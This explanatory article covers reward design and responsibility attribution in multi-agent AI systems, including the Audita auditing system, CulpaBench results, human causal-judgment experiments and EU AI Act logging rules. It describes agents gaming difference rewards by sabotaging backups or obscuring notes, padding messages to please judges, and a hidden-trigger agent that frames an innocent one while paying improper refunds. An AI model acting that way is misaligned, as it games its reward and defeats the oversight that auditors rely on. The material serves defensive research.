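Surio and colleagues checked the scores against estimates of the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, using 128 runs for each. Among decisions that made a noticeable difference, GRPO's score had the wrong sign 31.8% of the time, CRR's 21.7% and TWICE's 6.9%. Doubling GRPO's runs raised its average accuracy by only 0.7 points, so extra computing alone does not explain TWICE's gain. TWICE works best with tools that return the same result each time, but it still beat CRR by 1.7 points when the researchers randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages.

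### The incentive to be indispensable

An agent can raise its difference reward by improving the team's result or by worsening the result the team would get without it. Suppose a support agent and a colleague resolve 90% of cases together, and the colleague could resolve 80% alone using the agent's notes. The agent's difference reward is 0.1. If the agent starts writing notes that only it can understand, and the colleague can then resolve only 20% of cases alone, the agent's reward rises to 0.7 even though the two still resolve 90% together.

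This works only if the agent can affect the runs that leave it out. In CCPO, the Solver's separate attempt starts from the original question, so the Thinker's current message can't affect it. A shared memory that persists between runs would give an agent more opportunities to affect those runs.

Shapley values do not remove the incentive. Two interchangeable checkers get 1/2 each, but if one disables the other, its value rises to 1. The problem could also arise without any agent learning to exploit the reward, because a company that repeatedly kept the agents whose removal did the most damage would tend to select agents that others depended on.

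Published evidence of reward exploitation in agent teams mostly concerns other behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, lists five recurring kinds:

- starting extra agents that do no useful work, to earn a bonus for working in parallel
- contributing little while sharing the team's reward
- padding messages to please a judge
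- making unnecessary tool calls
- drifting together with a judge from the same model family, until the judge's scores mean little

The list includes no agent that weakens a backup to raise its own score. For now, the argument for expecting this behaviour is based on how the reward works.

Evidence from Surio and colleagues suggests that this kind of training can remove steps that add little. When they penalized a search agent 0.05 per search, TWICE raised its average score after penalties from 34.9 to 44.3 and cut its searches from 2.41 to 1.92. Comparisons with runs that answered earlier had exposed unnecessary searches. Removing those searches was intended, but the same process could remove a backup safety check if the primary check never failed during training.

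One remedy is to measure the result without an agent in runs that the agent can't influence, and to apply the score only to the step it describes. Another is to make bonuses temporary. The developers of Kimi K2.5, a model that coordinates up to 100 helper agents, added bonuses for working in parallel and for helpers finishing their tasks. They reduced both bonuses to zero over the course of training so that the final model would optimise for the task itself. Zhang notes that the developers did not publish the schedule for this reduction and that there is no theory of how to choose one.

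A developer who wants to keep both refund checks can also switch each one off at random in 10% of training runs. Each check is then essential in about a tenth of the runs in which it operates, so it is worth about 0.1, five times the penalty for running it. This prepares the team for one checker failing, but an instruction that fools both would still get through.

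## From cause to responsibility

In the AND case of the refund, the attacker, the employee who wrote the mistaken note, and a supervisor who approved the payment may all be but-for causes of the loss. Knowing what the loss depended on is not enough for the company to decide who should answer for it.

### Duty, breach, foresight and alternatives

Liability for negligence, as Du and Chen describe it in *Audita* (2026), depends on whether a party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference to the outcome, and what harm the outcome did. Suppose the supervisor must check the order before approving any refund over $500. If she approves an $800 refund without looking, she breaches her duty. If she makes every required check and still approves a refund on a forged order, her approval is a cause of the loss but not a breach. If she skips the check on a refund that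 the agent has already paid, she breaches her duty, but the breach makes no difference to the outcome.

People usually also ask whether the party could have foreseen the harm and could have acted differently. A supervisor whose screen has no button for refusing a payment seems less responsible for approving it. Frankfurt's neuroscientist example challenges the condition that the party could have acted differently, because Jones seems responsible even though the neuroscientist would have stopped him from doing anything else. Similarly, the missing button is a weak excuse for a supervisor who never considered refusing the payment.

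Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, put foresight into a formula. They measure a party's causal contribution as

κ = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm without the party's decisions)

A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonably informed person in its role could have foreseen the harm, and 0 otherwise. The standard is objective so that nobody can escape responsibility by keeping poor records or skipping safety assessments. Any responsibility left over goes to the institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through certification or monitoring.

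But κ measures the effect of removing a cause, so it fails when causes are redundant. In the OR case, κ is 0 for both the attacker and the author of the note, so the formula assigns all the responsibility to institutions and none to the person who planted the instruction.

An adversary could exploit this deliberately. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating agent systems, use the term attribution laundering for spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause. To detect it, they compare the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing each one:

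(effect of removing all − sum of single effects) / effect of removing all

The result is 1 in the OR case and −1 in the AND case. A value near 1 shows that the combination caused the harm, but not that anyone intended it. Sardianos and colleagues point out that backups installed for reliability have the same structure.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern treat knowledge as a matter of degree. They define a party's blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted:

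blame = Σ P(s) × (degree of responsibility in s)

where the sum runs over every situation s that the party considered possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. None of the marksmen knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

We can apply this to the note's author in the OR case. The note's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the agent also reads a planted instruction and 1 if it does not. Suppose the author thought the note had a 2% chance of containing a mistake and a 10% chance of being accompanied by a planted instruction. The author's blame is then 0.02 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.019. But if a single rereading would have revealed the mistake, we might say that the author should have known about it. By that standard, the blame is 0.95.

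The answer therefore changes by a factor of fifty depending on whether it is based on what a party believed or what it should have believed, and rerunning the agent can't settle which to use. A language model's beliefs are even harder to establish. An investigator can read the text an agent received, but that doesn't show how likely the agent considered each outcome.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

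Du and Chen's system, Audita, avoids estimating beliefs. It compares what each party did with the messages it had received and with a list of duties. They designed it for incidents involving AI agents, robots and human supervisors who give one another instructions. It has five stages:

1. **Record.** Each message contains its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on and the change it is meant to bring about. The author signs it digitally, and the system seals it into a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.
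2. **Gate.** Audita drops any command whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the harm.
3. **Grade.** It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages. A cause made up of |X| messages, found by freezing |W| others, gets a grade of 1/(|X| + |W|). Each party receives the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages.
4. **Replay.** It reruns the incident with the cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
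5. **Verdict.** It checks each party's conduct against its duties, and finds a party culpable only if the party breached a duty and has a grade above 0.

In the run where the agent pays before opening the mistaken note, the gate drops the note because it triggered no payment. Du and Chen connect the gate to Hall's idea of production and the grade to his idea of dependence.

Sardianos and colleagues object that the degree of responsibility does not fit the modified definition, but Audita, like the earlier work on team plans, uses the version adapted to that definition.

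The system also handles omissions by overseers. If a supervisor had a duty to halt a robot and sent no halt, the missing message becomes a variable in the model. In the simulations, the test inserts the halt that the supervisor's policy would have produced from the recorded sensor readings. An omission enters the model only if someone had a duty to act. This rule excludes the Queen's failure to water the flowers, but it makes the list of causes depend on norms. That is less of a problem if the company writes down the duties before anything goes wrong, because an investigator then cannot choose them to fit a suspect.

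### Results on live failures

Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner passed each problem to three solvers, an aggregator combined their answers under a declared rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers injected faults and examined 145 failures. In 138 of them, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty. Labeling those failures with a single cause would have left out the aggregator.

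They measured error as the total difference between each method's responsibility scores and the correct ones:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge reading the log | 0.589 |
| Single-step tests, as in CausalFlow | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, deployable version | 0.159 |

The deployable version is not given the right answer to a problem. It checks only whether each agent carried out its duties, for example whether a solver gave the answer its own working led to. It did slightly better than the version with the answers because, under the correct scores, an honest mistake does not count against a solver.

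Without duties, Audita did no better than single-step tests. The improvement from 0.408 to 0.159 therefore came from the list of duties, which the competing methods did not have. A fairer comparison would give them the same list, for example by setting the Shapley value of every compliant agent to 0. Even without the list, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita on the smallest model tested (0.041 against 0.111).

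Audita also needs to rerun the incident. A reduced version that only read the log named the right agent in 40.8% of the 184 fixed logs in Who&When, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for judges using the same model.

### CulpaBench

To test specific causal structures, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a facility with several robots. The table shows the average error over 300 accidents of each kind. The judge read the whole log at once.

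| What happened | Judge | Single-step tests | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: either of two commands was enough | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Inert twin: the same two commands, but a lock stopped the second from taking effect | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Preemption: a halt stopped one dangerous command, and a later command did the harm | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Omission: a supervisor failed to send a required halt | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
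| Delegation: one agent made an error and others passed it on | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Audita's error was 0 in every row. The first two kinds of accident have identical transcripts, so a method that reads only the transcript must give the same verdict for both and get one of them wrong. Audita can distinguish them because its record includes whether each command took effect.

In another 300 accidents, an outside event caused the harm and nobody was responsible. Audita named no one, but the language-model judges named a culprit every time in all three formats tested, even though the prompt allowed "NONE" as an answer.

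The judges also struggled with 74 accidents in which a robot started up during maintenance because nobody had sent the required halt. They blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the researchers listed the silent supervisor as a candidate. Existing benchmarks may also miss responsibility for failing to act. In 58.7% of the Who&When logs, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate the work stayed silent through the decisive error, and a different agent was labeled responsible.

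Omissions are common in real accidents too. Du and Chen based most of the structures on 42 public records of robot accidents. Eleven involved a missing safeguard or an absent supervisor, and seven more involved an unexpected startup during maintenance. None involved redundant causes, and they took that structure from law and philosophy instead.

### What a score of zero error means

The correct answers on CulpaBench come from the same definition that Audita uses. Separately written code reran each simulated accident with commands removed, calculated degrees of responsibility, and kept them only for parties that had breached a duty. Audita's perfect score is good evidence that its program calculates this quantity correctly, including the parts that depend on the physics of the simulation, but not that the quantity is the right measure of responsibility.

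The scoring also penalises methods that measure something other than the degree of responsibility. In the AND case of the refund, each text has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. If both texts came from parties in breach, this scoring would give the Shapley values an error of 1, although they correctly divide one refund between two causes. The live results have the same limitation, because Du and Chen scored them against degrees of responsibility adjusted for duties.

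Some of the findings don't depend on the choice of definition. Under any reasonable definition, it would be an error to hold someone responsible for harm that an outside event caused, or for an effect that a lock prevented. Accident investigators or judges could independently test the other findings by assessing the same incidents without seeing the formula.

### Making an innocent party a cause

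A malicious party can make an innocent one a but-for cause. Suppose one agent, V, routinely posts "order found" when it locates a customer's order. Another agent, Q, secretly adopts a rule to pay an improper refund if V's message is present and to behave normally otherwise. V posts its message and Q pays the refund. If an investigator deletes V's message and replays the run, Q behaves normally and the company keeps its money. V's message therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1.

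The refund did depend on V's message, so the result is true, and more reruns or a better placebo would not change it. The investigator's only mistake would be to conclude that V was to blame.

Q is also a but-for cause in this version, so an investigator would at least find both Q and V. Q is harder to find in a second version. Suppose Q's normal behaviour would have led to the refund whatever V did, but Q holds back so that the refund depends on V's message. Restoring Q's normal behaviour would not have prevented the refund, so Q's decision to hold back is not a but-for cause of it, even though that decision made the refund depend on V.

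Du and Chen ran both attacks in a total of 600 incidents. The innocent party's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but because it had breached no duty, Audita never found it culpable. Audita also identified the attacker by replaying the incident with the attacker's registered normal policy instead of its actual conduct and checking whether the outcome still depended on the innocent party. Du and Chen derived the attacks from their own theorems, and they acknowledge that the tests show whether the program works as intended, not how it would perform against other attacks.

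### The guarantees and their assumptions

Du and Chen prove that Audita never finds a party culpable if that party's signed conduct complied with its duties, even if all the other parties conspire against it. They say this is true by construction, because a breach can depend only on what a party sent, failed to send and had received, so nobody else's accusation can create one.

Other guarantees concern tampering. Forged messages fail the signature check and change nothing. On an unsigned copy of the record, the same forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 tests. Deleting a message makes the verdict less precise. If someone deletes one of two redundant commands, for example, the other command's degree of responsibility becomes a range from 1/2 to 1, and Audita reports whose message is missing.

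Du and Chen also prove that no rule lets an auditor who has only the record clear every agent that follows its duties and also convict every agent that gives a harmful wrong answer. An agent that follows its duties sometimes makes an honest mistake that causes harm, and the auditor would have to both clear and convict it.

The guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- **Exact replay.** The system can run again with identical results. For a commercially hosted model, Audita can offer only a statistical estimate.
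- **A complete channel.** The parties influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible.
- **Safe keys.** Nobody steals a signing key, so a signature shows who acted.

None of the guarantees covers whether the duties are right. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duty standard, 69.8% of the culpability verdicts flipped. A company could clear its own agents by giving them undemanding duties, and every signature and replay would still pass verification. Du and Chen conclude that a verdict must come with the duty standard used to reach it.

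### How people assign causation to AI

Judges and juries also rely on common sense about causes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people in the UK and the US make such causal judgments. Participants read a story in which a human and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100. In some versions the human gave the instruction and the AI did the hacking, and in others they swapped roles. The table shows the average ratings of how far each party caused the losses.

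| Instruction | Who gave it | Who did the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| "Make money by hacking banks" | human, 82.0 | AI, 62.2 |
| "Make money by hacking banks" | AI, 56.3 | human, 84.4 |
| "Make money" | human, 50.9 | AI, 79.5 |
| "Make money" | AI, 27.4 | human, 92.7 |

When the instruction specified the crime, participants considered the human the greater cause, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When it specified only the goal, they chose whoever had decided to hack as the greater cause. In every role, they rated a human higher than an AI that did the same thing. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI carrying out an order as less free to refuse than a human.

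These ratings do not follow the but-for test. In the first row of the table, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the human as without the AI, but they gave the human a blame rating of 87 and the AI 47.

Another experiment added the AI's developer. Participants considered the developer a major cause and rated it about the same whether it had ignored a known danger or had never tested for dangers. Including the developer lowered the ratings of the human user but barely affected those of the AI.

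The way a story divided up the AI also mattered. In the version where the user asked only for money, the user's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0 when the story split the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, although the user had done the same thing. The two ratings come from separate experiments whose participants differed in average age (38 and 45), so the split may not explain the whole drop. If the split explains much of it, a company could reduce the blame its users receive by naming more components in an incident report. Audita's grade, by contrast, does not change when one party splits its command into several messages.

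All five experiments used the same kind of crime, and they describe how people judge responsibility, not how people should judge it. Sardianos and colleagues cite another study in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments. An auditor should therefore not expect a court to agree with a formula's result just because the formula is precise.

### What EU law requires

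The EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system. The right is set out in *Article 86*, available from the AI Act Service Desk on a European Commission site, and covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except for one category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

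Mahale notes that credit scoring is on the Annex III list. A bank would have to explain what part its AI system played in refusing a loan, but not which document or step inside the system led to the refusal.

Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, according to a manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), the social affairs ministry. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change that date. But it moved the start date for the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product safety laws. These rules include Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to log events automatically.

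Mahale concludes that for about sixteen months people have a right to an explanation, but nobody has a duty under the Act to keep the logs that could support one. The right may be weaker than that suggests. The amendment also deferred the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the deferred date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this could exempt many deployers from Article 86 for now.

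The logging duty will be fairly general even when it applies. According to Mahale, the logs have to help people spot risks and monitor the system as a whole, and the Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months. A European standard on logging is in preparation, but the draft is not public.

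On Mahale's reading, providers already have a duty to investigate the causes of a serious incident after reporting it. They must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of those causes. An investigator who wants to ablate parts of the system would therefore be wise to work on a copy.

Sardianos and colleagues note that the EU withdrew a proposed law that would have helped people who sue over a harm by letting courts presume causation in some cases.

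To attribute a decision to one of an agent's steps, an investigator needs more detailed records than the Act requires. Mahale describes three further levels of record. The first preserves the order of the steps. The second lets someone change one step and replay the rest with the original randomness, which makes the removal test possible. The third supports an attribution that an opponent can challenge, including its margin of uncertainty.

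To assign responsibility, an investigator also needs to know what duties each party had at the time and what information had reached it. Before anyone names a responsible party, Sardianos and colleagues would also require that independent witnesses in separate organisations recorded the same events, and that the organisations arranged this before the incident.
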